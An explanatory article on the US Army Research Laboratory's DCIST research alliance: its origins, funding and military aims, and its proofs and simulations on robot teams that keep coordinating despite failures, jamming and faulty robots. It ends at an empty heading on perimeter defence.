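# The Army Research Laboratory's DCIST alliance and its research on teams of cooperating robots

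## What the alliance is, who runs it and what the Army wants from it

The Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST) Collaborative Research Alliance is a research programme on teams of cooperating robots. The US Army Research Laboratory, which conducts and funds long-term science for the Army, started it in September 2017 with a group of universities led by the University of Pennsylvania. Its researchers study how ground and aerial robots can build a shared map, divide up a task, pass messages over unreliable radio links, and keep working after some robots break down or an enemy jams or destroys them. Much of the work consists of algorithms, which the researchers evaluate through mathematical proofs, simulations or experiments with small groups of real robots.

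### How the alliance came about

A Collaborative Research Alliance is based on a cooperative agreement, which differs from an ordinary grant in that the funding agency takes part in the work. *Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST) Collaborative Research Alliance* (Piekarski, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Technical Management Group, made up of staff from the laboratory and the leading universities, steers the research and writes a detailed plan for each two-year period. Army scientists therefore help choose the problems, and they also do some of the research.

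The laboratory had run similar partnerships since the 1990s, and two of them led up to DCIST. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Collaborative Technology and Research Alliances*, an alliance on very small robots, Micro Autonomous Systems and Technology, began in 2008, and one on robotics more broadly began in 2010. The robotics alliance concentrated on making individual robots more intelligent. Its long-term aim was a robot with intelligence approaching that of a dog, according to the U.S. Army's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), a yearly document that explains research spending to Congress. The same document shows funding for the small-robot alliance falling from $6.8 million in fiscal year 2017 to nothing in 2018, when DCIST receives its first $4.2 million. DCIST took the small-robot alliance's place in the budget, while the robotics alliance continued.

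The alliance's subject came out of meetings that the Army Research Laboratory hosted between November 2015 and January 2016 to plan a long-term strategy for Army science. "Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems" was one of the six topics, and a formal notice followed in February 2017. The Army Contracting Command's *Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST) Collaborative Research Alliance (CRA)* (2017) describes the kind of system the Army had in mind for 2040 and beyond. It would have anywhere from tens of machines to swarms of them, large and small, fast and slow, in the air and on the ground, spread over a wide area where an opponent is active. Soldiers would also be part of the system, both commanding it and serving as "sensor nodes within the team".

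### Why a team should not depend on one computer

Suppose an earthquake has brought down part of an office block, and a rescue crew sends in one small drone and five wheeled robots to look for survivors. The simplest way to run them is with a centralised planner, a single computer that receives all the information and decides what every robot does. If the computer is in a truck outside, this works well as long as the truck has contact with all six robots. The planner can avoid sending two robots to the same room, and it can redirect the nearest one when a microphone picks up a voice.

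If the truck loses power or concrete blocks the radio signal, all six robots still function, but none has a map of the whole building or any instruction beyond its last one. Engineers call the planning computer a single point of failure. Adding robots does not reduce this risk. If the planner has a one-in-ten chance of failing during the search, a team of sixty has the same one-in-ten chance of losing all direction as a team of six.

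Piekarski and colleagues add less dramatic drawbacks. A central computer cannot respond quickly to new data, and a network in which every robot reports to one receiver cannot guarantee good service to every robot in a large team. A robot that loses contact also has to store everything it finds until it reconnects, so the others cannot use its discoveries in the meantime.

The crew could instead give each robot its own search routine. The robots would then no longer depend on the truck, but two of them may search the same corridor while none searches the stairwell. If a falling ceiling disables one robot, no other robot has a record that its rooms still need a visit. The University of Pennsylvania's engineering school used much the same example when it announced the award, saying that robots with only fixed, individual instructions could leave gaps in the search of a disaster site once hazards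 had damaged some of them (Penn Engineering, 2017).

DCIST concentrates on the alternative, distributed control, in which each robot decides what to do from what it senses and the messages it gets from nearby robots. A robot that has finished the east wing sends that fact to whichever robots are in range, and they cross the wing off their own lists. If it later stops transmitting, its neighbours can divide the rest of its work. The drawback is that every robot acts on partial and often outdated information. Movement also changes which robots can reach each other by radio, so a robot that goes deeper into the building to see more may cut itself off from the team. Researchers in the alliance use the term "perception-action-communication loop" for this repeated cycle of sensing, exchanging messages and moving, in which each step affects the others.

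Piekarski and colleagues acknowledge that a centralised planner may perform robustly in small and medium-sized teams, though they do not say how many robots count as medium-sized. They also criticise the distributed systems that already existed, which typically relied on hand-written simplifications of sensors and motors and on procedures for making all robots agree on one picture of the world. They argue that these simplifications break down in changing surroundings, especially hostile ones, and frequently do not extend to large numbers of robots. The argument for a new programme is therefore strongest for large teams with poor radio contact and an active opponent. A centralised planner may well be the better choice for six robots in an office block with a good signal.

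The rescue team in the example is also heterogeneous, meaning that its robots differ in how they move, sense, compute or communicate. According to *Smarter robot swarms could change warfare*, from the Association of the United States Army, mixing robots is useful because a flying robot may get around obstacles more skilfully, while a ground robot may have the energy to travel further. However, mixing complicates planning because the robots can't always stand in for each other. Losing one of five wheeled robots slows the search, but losing the only drone may put the upper floors out of reach.

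Resilience is a team's ability to keep doing its task after losing robots, sensors or links to failure or attack. In a heterogeneous team, it depends on which robots remain as well as how many. In Penn Engineering's announcement, DCIST's director, Vijay Kumar, described the aim as networks with loose connections that can change during a mission, so that no single event brings down the whole network. Kumar's examples were crashed teammates, a missing GPS signal and an interrupted cloud service, all of which can happen without enemy action.

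### The award, the members and the research areas

Penn Engineering announced the five-year, $27 million award on 10 October 2017. Kumar, a roboticist, was also dean of the school. The U.S. Army's *Battlefield internet technologies, interconnected robots focus of new Army programs* (2017), published the same day, named the other members. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) would each lead a research area, and the University of California's San Diego and Berkeley campuses and the University of Southern California would take part.

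Those six universities have formed the core, and others have joined for particular pieces of work. Piekarski and colleagues also list the University of Cambridge and New York University under the plan for fiscal years 2019 and 2020. Some partners had a much smaller part. The University of Maryland (2019), for example, recorded a one-year subaward of $85,000.

DCIST has three research areas, which its members call thrusts. Each has one leader from the laboratory and one from a university, which extends the joint planning to individual projects. The leaders below are the ones Piekarski and colleagues credit in 2022.

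| Research area | Leaders | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed intelligence | Nick Roy (MIT), Ethan Stump (Army Research Laboratory) | Shared maps, joint planning, learning across a team, use of limited radio capacity |
| Heterogeneous group control | Magnus Egerstedt (Georgia Tech), Christopher Kroninger (Army Research Laboratory) | Assigning tasks to unlike robots, acting against an opposing team, working with people |
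| Adaptive and resilient behaviours | George Pappas (University of Pennsylvania), Jonathan Fink (Army Research Laboratory) | Coping with lost robots, failed sensors, jammed radio, deception and sudden changes |

The research areas overlap in practice. To assign tasks well, a team has to reassign them when a robot fails, and the quality of a shared map is limited by the radio links the robots use to build it. The alliance therefore also runs what it calls cross-disciplinary experiments, which combine methods from several research areas in one scenario. Most of that integration began in a simulator, and the first trials of mixed air and ground teams followed in late 2020.

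### What the Army wants from it

The universities and the Army have described the purpose of this research quite differently. Penn Engineering's announcement lists finding and rescuing hostages, humanitarian work, and collecting information at the sites of terrorist attacks or natural disasters as examples. It presents the robots as future first responders, and Kumar speaks of letting people "respond by projecting their intelligence without directly coming in harm's way". Georgia Tech's *Army Grant Supports Development of Intelligent, Adaptive and Resilient Robot Teams* lists the same missions in the same words. Both announcements mention "contested environments", the military term for places where an opponent tries to interfere, but include little about who the opponent might be.

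Piekarski and colleagues open their 2022 report with the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which they say showed that drones are becoming decisive in combat. Their goals for the programme include giving the Army the ability "to counter and neutralize an adverse force". They also describe creating dilemmas for the adversary and using robots to support reconnaissance, breach and attack as well as protection and supply.

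The military aim was public from the beginning, so these two documents don't show a humanitarian project turning into a military one. In the February 2017 notice the Army asked for "technical and operational superiority", and in its October announcement Philip Perconti, then director of the laboratory, spoke of filling gaps in scientific knowledge to ensure "overmatch", the Army's word for a decisive advantage over an opponent. The examples given in 2017 differed according to the intended readers. The war broke out three years after the award, in the last days of the period that the 2022 report covers, so it can only have served as a later illustration.

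The difference in purpose matters little for much of the research. An algorithm that lets the remaining robots take over a lost robot's rooms can be used after an earthquake or under fire. The difference matters when the robots face an intelligent opponent, who may target the robot whose loss would do the most harm. A method that copes with random breakdowns can fail against such an attack.

The alliance's combined scenarios include this second kind of trouble by design. In route reconnaissance, air and ground robots look for a safe way through a contested town while trying to stay hidden from the opposing side. In perimeter defence, a robot team intercepts intruders before they reach a protected zone. The 2022 report links the results to Army programmes on ground manoeuvre and, through them, to plans for new combat vehicles and aircraft.

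Piekarski and colleagues also give technical reasons why the Army cannot simply wait for the car industry. A company that develops self-driving cars can map its routes beforehand, while an army may have to cross damaged roads or woodland for which it has no training data. GPS and communication networks may be unavailable, and opposing forces may use crewed and uncrewed machines designed to defeat the robots. The Army pays for DCIST from its budget for basic research, the earliest of the Pentagon's research stages, and has never described the alliance as a project to build a finished system. Perconti said such work should inform fighting needs 20 to 40 years in the future.

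### Output, money and present status

The 2022 report, which is 123 pages long and covers October 2018 to September 2020, is the fullest public account of the alliance. Two managers from the laboratory and two professors from the University of Pennsylvania wrote it, and the leaders of the research areas and projects supplied the descriptions of their own achievements. It is a progress report by the people who ran and did the work, so any claim in it that a method advanced the state of the art needs checking against the underlying paper.

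Piekarski and colleagues count 29 journal papers and 237 conference papers from the third quarter of 2018 to the third quarter of 2020. The programme supported 107 doctoral students, 32 postdoctoral researchers, 36 master's students and six undergraduates. Several papers won prizes, including the 2020 award for the best paper in robot vision at ICRA, one of the main robotics conferences. These figures measure activity and, through the prizes, the regard of other researchers. They don't measure how often a robot team finishes its task after losing a member, which is what dependability would mean to a soldier or a rescue crew.

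The government has committed more money to DCIST than the $27 million over five years announced in 2017. In May 2017 the Army planned to give the alliance about $28.9 million in basic research money over fiscal years 2018 to 2022. A May 2024 copy of the award record from HigherGov, a company that republishes federal award records, lists $33.3 million in legally committed funds. It also shows that the end date was changed from 31 August 2027 to 8 April 2025. The original end date was ten years after the start, so the 2017 announcement probably described only the first half of a longer possible programme.

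A later copy from HigherGov lists obligations of $43.1 million and an end date of 31 December 2027. It shows the agreement as 74 per cent complete, which corresponds to late April 2025, shortly after the agreement would otherwise have expired. The Army had evidently extended it by then.

The laboratory's own list of programmes contradicts the idea that the alliance closed in April 2025. A copy of the U.S. Army's *Collaborative Research Alliance (CRA)* page stored in June 2026 includes DCIST among seven named alliances and has a separate entry for completed ones. The list gives no end dates, so it is consistent with December 2027 but cannot confirm it.

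## What has been proved about coordination under failure and attack

The alliance's strongest evidence about failure and attack comes from mathematical proof. Simulations cover only the cases researchers run, and there are too many to run them all. An attacker who can disable any three robots out of ten has 120 choices at each moment, which makes about 600 billion billion different sequences over ten moments. A proof can cover all of them by establishing a worst-case guarantee, which is a lower limit on performance that holds in every case meeting the stated assumptions. The guarantee does not apply to other cases, which an intelligent opponent has every reason to look for.

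### Planning in turn

Suppose several robots must choose paths that together give the most information about a building. Comparing every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten robots with 100 possible paths each have 10²⁰ joint plans. A common shortcut is to let the robots plan one after another. The first picks the best path for itself, the second picks the path that adds most to the first, and so on. Cai, Schlotfeldt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Non-Monotone Energy-Aware Information Gathering for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* that earlier researchers had proved the result is always worth at least half as much as the best joint plan, whatever order the robots plan in.

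The guarantee requires a score that is monotone, meaning that an extra measurement never lowers it. The score must also be submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Adding a path to a small set of paths must raise the score by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. For example, a second photograph of a room usually adds less information than the first.

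For example, suppose robot 1 can view site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 9.9. Robot 2 can view only A, and a second view of the same site adds nothing. If robot 1 plans first, it chooses A, robot 2 has nothing to add, and the team scores 10. The best plan sends robot 1 to B and robot 2 to A, for 19.9, so planning in turn gets just over half the best score. If robot 2 had planned first, the team would have found the best plan, but robots usually can't know the right order beforehand.

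A short proof shows that the plan the robots make in turn always scores at least half as much as the best plan. Suppose all the paths from the best plan are added to the robots' plan. Extra views never hurt, so the combined score is at least as high as the best plan's. Because of diminishing returns, each path adds no more at the end than it would have when its robot was choosing, and that robot chose a path at least as good. The added paths therefore contribute no more in total than the original plan's score, so the best plan scores at most twice as much as the original.

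### Restoring a guarantee when energy has a price

Cai and colleagues subtract a penalty from the information score for the energy robots use in moving. If the penalty for robot 2's useless trip to A is 3, the team's score drops from 10 to 7. The best plan now scores 16.9, so the team achieves only 41 per cent of the best score. The proof fails at its first step because an extra view can now lower the score.

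Letting robot 2 stay at home would bring the score back to 10, but this doesn't restore the guarantee in general. Suppose both robots can view A, still worth 10, and the trip takes 9 off the score if robot 1 makes it and nothing if robot 2 does. Robot 1 plans first and goes, because it gains 1 by going. Robot 2 then can't add anything, so the team ends with 1, although sending only robot 2 would have earned 10. If robot 1's trip took off 9.9 instead, the team would get one hundredth of the best score. The follow-up paper *Energy-Aware, Collision-Free Information Gathering for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2022) gives the same reason for the failure, which is that these methods only add paths and never remove one.

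Local search can remove paths it has already chosen. It starts with the single best path and repeatedly tries to delete a path, add one or swap one for another, keeping any change that improves the score by more than a small threshold. When no change improves the score enough, it runs a second round using only the paths left out of the first plan and returns the better of the two plans. In the first energy example, round one starts with robot 1 at A and stops there with a score of 10. Round two can't use that path, so it starts with robot 1 at B, adds robot 2 at A and reaches the best score of 16.9.

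The original version of this search needs every robot's possible paths in one place. In the distributed version by Cai and colleagues, each robot searches its own paths and broadcasts a proposed change when it finds an improvement. All robots then apply the first proposal they receive. Both versions guarantee a score of at least 1/(4(1 + ε)) of the best possible score, where ε is a positive number that sets the threshold. Cai and colleagues used ε = 1 in their simulations, which guarantees at least one eighth of the best score.

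This guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. The theorem requires scores that are never negative, so Cai and colleagues first add a constant equal to the team's largest possible energy penalty. In the example, that constant is 3 and the best score becomes 19.9. One eighth of this is about 2.5, or −0.5 after subtracting the constant, which is worse than the 0 the team would score by leaving both robots at home. The evidence that the method works well in practice therefore comes mostly from simulation.

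Those simulations used two to ten ground robots tracking an equal number of moving targets, with 50 trials for each team size. Compared with a naive distributed version of the same search, the method saved up to 60 per cent of communication and 80 to 92 per cent of computation on average. The computing savings came largely from checking promising paths first. Because of diminishing returns, a path that isn't valuable enough on its own can't be valuable enough as an addition to any plan. The robots saved messages by only adding paths at first, which avoided many small swaps.

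Distributed local search also scored higher than planning in turn, and the gap widened as the team gained robots that use a lot of energy to move. However, it took longer and sent more messages than planning in turn, which needs only nine rounds of communication for ten robots. Keeping only the best tenth of each robot's paths shortened the search and still scored higher than planning in turn, but the guarantee no longer applied.

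In a second simulation, one drone and two ground robots had to observe ten fixed targets in an arena with mud that hindered the ground robots and wind that hindered the drone. In one trial, the drone planned first and hovered near easy targets, and the ground robots then avoided the mud and missed several other targets. Local search sent the drone over the mud instead.

### Planning against the worst attack

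Unlike energy use, which is known in advance, an opponent can respond to the robots' plan. *Resilient Active Information Gathering with Mobile Robots* (2018) was the first paper to formulate the problem of planning against such an opponent for robots gathering information. Schlotfeldt, Tzoumas and Pappas (2021), in *Resilient Active Information Acquisition with Teams of Robots*, extended it to longer missions with repeated planning. The problem is a two-stage game in which the robots choose their paths, and then an attacker with perfect knowledge blinds up to k of them. The team looks for the paths that let the remaining robots collect the most information after the worst attack.

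In a simple example, two robots can each view site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 6. Without an attacker, they should split up and score 16. If they split up and an attacker can blind one robot, it will blind the one at A and leave the team with 6. Sending both robots to A guarantees 10, but the team also gets only 10 when nobody attacks.

Schlotfeldt and colleagues argue that watching for attacks and then changing the plan is not enough, because replanning takes time. If one step lasts half a second and a new plan takes two seconds to compute, the robots follow the old plan for four steps, and that plan has to withstand attacks in the meantime.

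Finding the best plan is generally too slow, so the algorithm guesses which robots the attacker would target. It picks the k robots that could contribute most, calls them "bait" and gives each its own best path. The remaining robots then plan one after another as if the bait robots did not exist. In the example, robot 1 becomes the bait and goes to A. Robot 2 ignores robot 1 and also goes to A, which produces the best possible plan.

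Schlotfeldt and colleagues bound the algorithm's loss with curvature, a measure of how far the robots' contributions can overlap. Curvature, written κ, is 0 when each robot adds the same amount whatever the others do, and 1 when the others can make some robot's contribution worthless. For a single planning period and a monotone, submodular score, the bait strategy secures at least this share of the best score that any plan could secure against the attack:

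½ × the largest of (1 − κ), 1/(k + 1) and 1/(n − k), where n is the number of robots.

The factor of one half comes from planning in turn. The attacker could always blind the bait robots, so no plan can guarantee more than the other robots could collect alone. Planning those robots in turn collects at least half of that amount. If the attacker blinds some of them instead, at least as many bait robots survive. Each survivor is worth at least as much on its own as any robot it replaces, so only overlap can reduce the score further. Even with complete overlap, one surviving bait robot is worth as much as any single robot lost, which gives the two fractions that don't depend on κ. For ten robots and three attacks, the guaranteed fraction is one half with no overlap and one eighth with complete overlap.

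The guarantee covers one planning period at a time and assumes the attack doesn't change during that period. Schlotfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee exists for the whole mission. In their simulations of target tracking, mapping and surveillance, the algorithm ran in real time and outperformed ordinary methods in which robots plan in turn. Its advantage was largest when there were many attacks. It also remained effective under random failures.

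They also assume that all robots can communicate with each other at any time, which is a strong assumption in a programme concerned with broken radio links. *Robust Multi-Robot Active Target Tracking Against Sensing and Communication Attacks* (2021) relaxes this assumption by letting the attacker cut links as well. Its algorithm converts the link attacks into an approximately equivalent number of sensor attacks and then plans against the total. This makes sense because a robot that can't deliver its measurements is of little more use to the team's shared estimate than one whose sensors are disabled. The algorithm still requires the maximum number of each kind of attack as an input.

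### Meeting on a schedule

Radio links also fail without an attacker when robots move apart. The alliance has worked on relay robots that carry a network with them, but Piekarski and colleagues still expect teams to lose contact at times. Xi Yu and M. Ani Hsieh of the University of Pennsylvania therefore designed routes in 2020 on which pairs of robots meet regularly at agreed places. Between meetings the robots can go out of range, so the team covers more ground than if it had to stay connected.

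Suppose four robots form a chain, and each neighbouring pair meets once every ten minutes. News from robot 1 reaches robot 2 within ten minutes and takes at most ten more to reach each robot after that, so the whole team has it within 30 minutes. The argument works for any number of robots if the meetings link the whole team, directly or through others. *Distributed State Estimation Using Intermittently Connected Robot Networks* (2018), which came from outside the alliance, proves an explicit limit on this delay for robots that meet in groups. If the schedule repeats every T rounds and the longest necessary chain contains L groups, information reaches every robot within L × (T − 1) rounds. With a five-round schedule and a chain of four groups, the maximum is 16 rounds.

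A short delay at one meeting can delay a message by much longer. If the three meetings in the chain of four robots happen at minutes 1, 2 and 3, a message crosses the team in three minutes. But if the first meeting slips by a minute and a half, to minute 2.5, robot 2 has already left robot 3 and must wait until minute 12 to meet it again. The message then arrives at minute 13, ten minutes late. Shen, Yu and Hsieh (2022), in *Topology Control of a Periodic Time-varying Communication Network with Stochastic Temporal Links*, estimate which uncertain meetings most harm the whole network, so that engineers can focus on making those reliable.

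Fixed schedules are also awkward for robots that have other work to do. In *Time-Aggregated Connectivity Maintenance for Multi-Robot Networks*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) let robots separate temporarily as long as the links they form within a set time window together connect the whole team. The robots don't have to follow identical loops, but they still have to get back in range before the window ends.

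### When some robots send false data

*Modular Robot Formation and Routing for Resilient Consensus* (Yu, Shishika and colleagues, 2020) studies a team of robots that has to agree on one number, such as a temperature, while some members send wrong values. Each robot collects the latest values from the robots it has met, discards the F highest and F lowest, and averages the rest with its own. F is the largest number of faulty robots that any robot may have among its contacts. If F is 1 and a robot receives 20, 21, 22 and 90, it drops 20 and 90. If the faulty robot reported 21.5 instead of 90, that value would pass the filter but do little harm.

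Because robots discard some of the values they receive, they need more contacts than ordinary connectivity guarantees. A robot with only one contact outside its group may discard that contact's value every time. The links formed over one full cycle must therefore be (2F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with 2F + 1 or more contacts outside its own group. That robot discards at most 2F values, so it always keeps at least one outside value, which draws the groups together.

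Checking a large network for this property is computationally very hard, so Yu and colleagues design formations that are guaranteed to have it. Robots circulate on small closed loops, and the loops fit together like tiles. Triangular loops of three robots can tolerate one faulty robot among any robot's contacts, while tolerating four requires loops of 15 robots. In simulations, the non-faulty robots reached agreement in all four formations tested, though more slowly with ten large loops than with a few.

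The theorem guarantees only agreement on a value within the range of the honest robots' starting values, but that value need not be their average. If the starting values run from 18 to 26, faulty robots may push the result towards either end. The design also assumes that all robots move at the same constant speed, which is hard to maintain on rubble.

### Learning one policy for several places

Robots can also learn how to act instead of planning each path. In reinforcement learning, a robot uses trial and error with rewards to improve its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In *A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and colleagues (2020) consider robots that each train in a different environment to learn one shared policy that works in all of them. Each robot repeatedly averages its policy settings with its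 neighbours' and then adjusts them to increase its own reward, so no central computer is needed. The robots share only these settings, not their observations.

A single task of this kind always has a best policy that is deterministic, so it picks the same action whenever the situation is the same, but several tasks together may not. For example, two buildings might have identical entrance halls, with survivors behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, while the wrong door leads back to the hall. Finding the survivors earns 1, and each wrong attempt multiplies the reward by 0.9. A robot that can't remember its last attempt and always goes left scores 1 in the first building and 0 in the second, for a total of 1. If it tosses a coin each time instead, it scores about 0.91 on average in each building, for a total of about 1.82.

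Combining tasks can also trap learning at a poor solution. Suppose turning left twice in one building reaches survivors worth 10, and turning right twice in the other reaches survivors worth 2. If the probabilities of turning left at the two junctions are p and q, the total score is 10pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). When p and q both start below one sixth, every small improvement makes right turns more likely, so learning stops at a score of 2, although always turning left would earn 10. Starting with even odds avoids the trap here, but in a realistic problem nobody knows which starting odds would avoid it.

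Zeng and colleagues prove that their method approaches a stationary point, where no small change brings improvement. In the two-junction example, that point can be the poor solution. They prove that the method finds the best policy only when the robots explore, in a balanced way, the situations their environments share, a condition they call restrictive. The example does not meet this condition, because a robot reaches the second junction only after turning left in one building and only after turning right in the other. The proofs also cover only policies stored as a table with an entry for each situation and action, not the neural networks that most robots would need.

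The best total may still be unacceptable, because the score of 10 comes from abandoning everyone in the second building. *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by constraining performance on each task, and gives a decentralised algorithm that converges to the best policy under those constraints.

### When the assumptions fail

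The guarantees against attack depend on setting the right limit on the number of attacks. Suppose three robots can each view either site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 6. If the team prepares for one attack, the bait strategy sends two robots to A and one to B, which secures at least 10. But an attacker that can blind two robots can blind both at A, leaving the team with 6. If the team prepares for two attacks, it sends all three robots to A and secures 10, but gives up site B even if no attack comes. The limit can't be proved and has to come from a judgement about the enemy. Piekarski and colleagues describe an alternative in which the risk of sensor failure rises as a robot gets closer to a hostile target, and the team weighs that risk against better tracking. This approach doesn't need a fixed limit, but it does need a good estimate of the risk.

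The guarantees about information apply only to predicted information, which the robots calculate from models of motion and sensing. In the first example of planning in turn, suppose that smoke hides site A and neither robot's model includes smoke. Both robots go to A and learn nothing, although a view of B would have been worth 9.9. The team gets none of the best score, but the proof that it gets at least half is still correct for the smoke-free building in the model. Alliance researchers have developed a method that lets robots learn about disturbances as they work and distinguish those they can overcome from those they can't. Piekarski and colleagues present it as a way to assign tasks, so it doesn't by itself make the guarantees on information gathering hold when the models are wrong.

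Perhaps the hardest condition to guarantee is that no robot's software has been compromised. In distributed local search, every robot applies the first proposed change it receives, assuming that the sender has calculated a real improvement. A compromised robot could propose deleting its teammates' most useful paths. The other robots know enough about each other's motion and sensors to check the claimed improvement, but the published algorithm does not include this check, and adding it would use up some of the computing time the algorithm saves.

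Recent work tries to identify dishonest robots instead of only limiting their influence. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks for Resilient Cooperation of Multirobot Systems*, Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025) study how robots can detect attacks themselves while links come and go arbitrarily, including when an enemy jams them. The robots need enough contact accumulated over time, but not the periodic meetings that Yu and colleagues rely on. In *Multi Agent Resilient Consensus Under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, honest robots use noisy evidence about how far to trust each neighbour, and can eventually identify even neighbours that misbehave only some of the time. The honest robots still reach agreement, though possibly on a different value than they would have without the malicious ones.

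A shared software flaw is a more serious problem for methods that assume a limit F on the number of faulty robots. That assumption is plausible when robots fail separately, for instance when a sensor breaks. But if all the robots run the same program, one flaw or successful intrusion can corrupt every robot at once, leaving no honest majority in a formation built to tolerate four faulty contacts.

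## What simulations show about learned team behaviour

Most of the proofs above cover algorithms with fixed rules that researchers can analyse by hand. The alliance has also trained neural networks to control robot teams, and almost all the evidence for these comes from simulation. Much of this work uses the graph neural network, in which each robot combines its own data with messages from its neighbours. Piekarski and colleagues call it the "fundamental enabling technology" for controlling large teams.

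### How a graph neural network works

The graph in the name is a diagram of the team's radio links, with a point for each robot and a line between any two robots that can communicate. Every robot starts with a value, such as a sensor reading, and sends it to its neighbours. It then repeatedly adds up the values it receives and sends on the total. Data can travel k links in k exchanges, so a robot can use information from teammates far outside its own radio range.

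The network then combines what each robot held at each stage, using a formula called a graph filter followed by a simple function σ:

y = σ(Σ hₖ Sᵏ x), where the sum runs from k = 0 to K

- x is the list of starting values, one for each robot.
- S is a table of the radio links. The entry for robots i and j is 1 if they can communicate and 0 if they can't. Multiplying by S replaces each robot's value with the sum of its neighbours' values.
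- Sᵏ means doing this k times, and K is the total number of exchanges. S⁰x is just x.
- hₖ is the weight on the values after k exchanges. Training sets these weights, and every robot uses the same ones.
- σ is the nonlinearity. A common choice replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, several filters in a row would do no more than one longer filter.
- y is the list of results, from which each robot works out its action.

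For example, three robots are in a line. Robot 2 can communicate with both of the others, but robots 1 and 3 are out of each other's range. Robot 1 has a reading of 4 and the others have 0. The weights are h₀ = 1, h₁ = −0.5 and h₂ = 0.25.

| Stage | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, x | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After one exchange, Sx | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| After two exchanges, S²x | 4 | 0 | 4 |
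| Weighted sum | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| After the nonlinearity, y | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Robot 3 ends with 1 because robot 2 passes on robot 1's reading. Robot 1 also gets its own reading back from robot 2, which raises its result from 4 to 5.

In practice each robot holds a list of numbers instead of a single number, and several filters run in sequence. Messages also take time. If each exchange takes one time step, data from three links away is three steps old when it arrives, and the robots have moved since.

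### Training by imitation

The alliance usually sets the weights by imitation learning. In a simulator, researchers record the decisions of a centralised planner that sees everything, along with the data each robot had at the time. They then adjust the weights until the network's outputs come close to those decisions, and after training the robots no longer need the planner.

A robot can't copy a decision that depends on information it never receives. Suppose the planner sends a robot left in half of the training examples and right in the other half, for reasons the robot can't detect. If training minimises the average squared error, the robot will learn to go straight ahead, which the planner never chose.

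Small mistakes can also take the robots into situations the planner never reached, so the recordings contain no examples of how to recover. In *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*, Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019) address this by letting the partly trained network choose some actions during training. They still record what the planner would have done, so the network also learns to correct its own mistakes.

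The controller can run on a team of any size because the robots share the same weights. Adding robots makes S larger but doesn't change the weights, so a robot with two neighbours does the same calculation in a team of ten or a hundred. Whether the controller still works well in a larger team depends on how closely each robot's surroundings resemble those in training.

### Flocking

Tolstaya and colleagues first applied the method to flocking, in which robots must match velocities without colliding. They simulated 100 robots as points on a plane, each with a radio range of 1 metre. The expert controller used every robot's position and velocity. For comparison, a local controller applied the same rule using only each robot's neighbours within radio range. They scored each controller by the variance of the robots' velocities, with lower variance being better.

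With two exchanges of messages, the learned controller brought the flock close to a common velocity and even spacing. Under the local controller, the robots scattered so quickly that they lost radio contact. Most of the improvement came from passing on messages, since a learned controller that used only data about immediate neighbours scored roughly ten times worse than versions with one to three exchanges. The method performed no worse with 150 robots.

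The local controller did better than the learned ones when the radio range was 4 metres. With that range and the starting density, a robot in the middle of the flock can communicate directly with about 16 others, so it needs relayed data less.

Piekarski and colleagues summarise these results by writing that the learned controllers' collisions and velocity variances are "within 4× and 7×" of those of existing decentralised controllers. Read literally, this would allow the learned controllers to be several times worse, which contradicts the paper's main finding. They may have meant several times better, but the paper doesn't make this clear. It reports velocity variance but no collision counts, and it states neither ratio.

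In a more realistic simulator with up to 50 quadrotors (drones with four rotors), a few drones sometimes moved too fast and left the flock. They kept flocking among themselves, but they were out of radio range and couldn't rejoin the others. Tolstaya and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any hard requirement to stay connected. The best learned controller used three exchanges and had trained in the realistic simulator. The same design did worse after training on idealised points, probably because it had adapted too closely to their perfect motion.

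### Visiting points on a map

In *Multi-Robot Coverage and Exploration using Spatial Graph Neural Networks* (Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues, 2020), a team must visit as many points of interest as possible in a limited time. The graph now includes places as well as robots. Waypoints 5 metres apart cover the free space, and at each step a robot moves to one of up to four adjacent waypoints.

The expert was a standard route-planning program that knew the whole map. The network learned from 2,000 of its solutions, each for four robots on a map with about 228 waypoints. On maps of this size, the expert found the best possible routes and scored 91.0 on average, while a greedy method that sends each robot to the nearest unvisited point scored 70.1. The learned controllers scored between the two, and they improved as data could travel further across the map, up to 19 steps. They needed less than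 0.3 seconds of computing per mission, compared with at least 13.5 seconds for an expert that replanned at every step. Part of this difference comes from the hardware, because the networks ran on a graphics processor and the expert ran on a single core of an ordinary processor.

The researchers then moved the same network to a map with 5,659 waypoints and teams of 10 to 100 robots. It consistently beat the greedy method, but the expert could no longer compute a solution, so nobody knows how far the learned routes were from the best ones. The small maps can't be used to estimate this, because the greedy method achieved 77 per cent of the best score there but its share could be quite different on a map 25 times as large.

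Piekarski and colleagues do report how far learned controllers were from the optimum on another task, in which any robot may go to any of several goals. The controllers took about 12 to 15 seconds longer than the optimum, and adding robots hardly changed this. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about coverage, where the robots must plan long routes instead of each reaching one goal.

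Tolstaya and colleagues also tested the coverage controller on ten simulated quadrotors in a city. The drones visited 610 points in 400 seconds, compared with 490 using the greedy method. But one central program ran the network for all ten drones, and each drone flew at its own altitude to avoid collisions, so the trial tested the quality of the routes but not distributed control.

Piekarski and colleagues conclude that a large heterogeneous team trained in this way can adapt to new maps and cope with lost radio links. The coverage paper supports only the claim about new maps, and only for identical robots. It lists intermittent communication among the problems to solve before the network can run on a real distributed team.

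### Defending a perimeter

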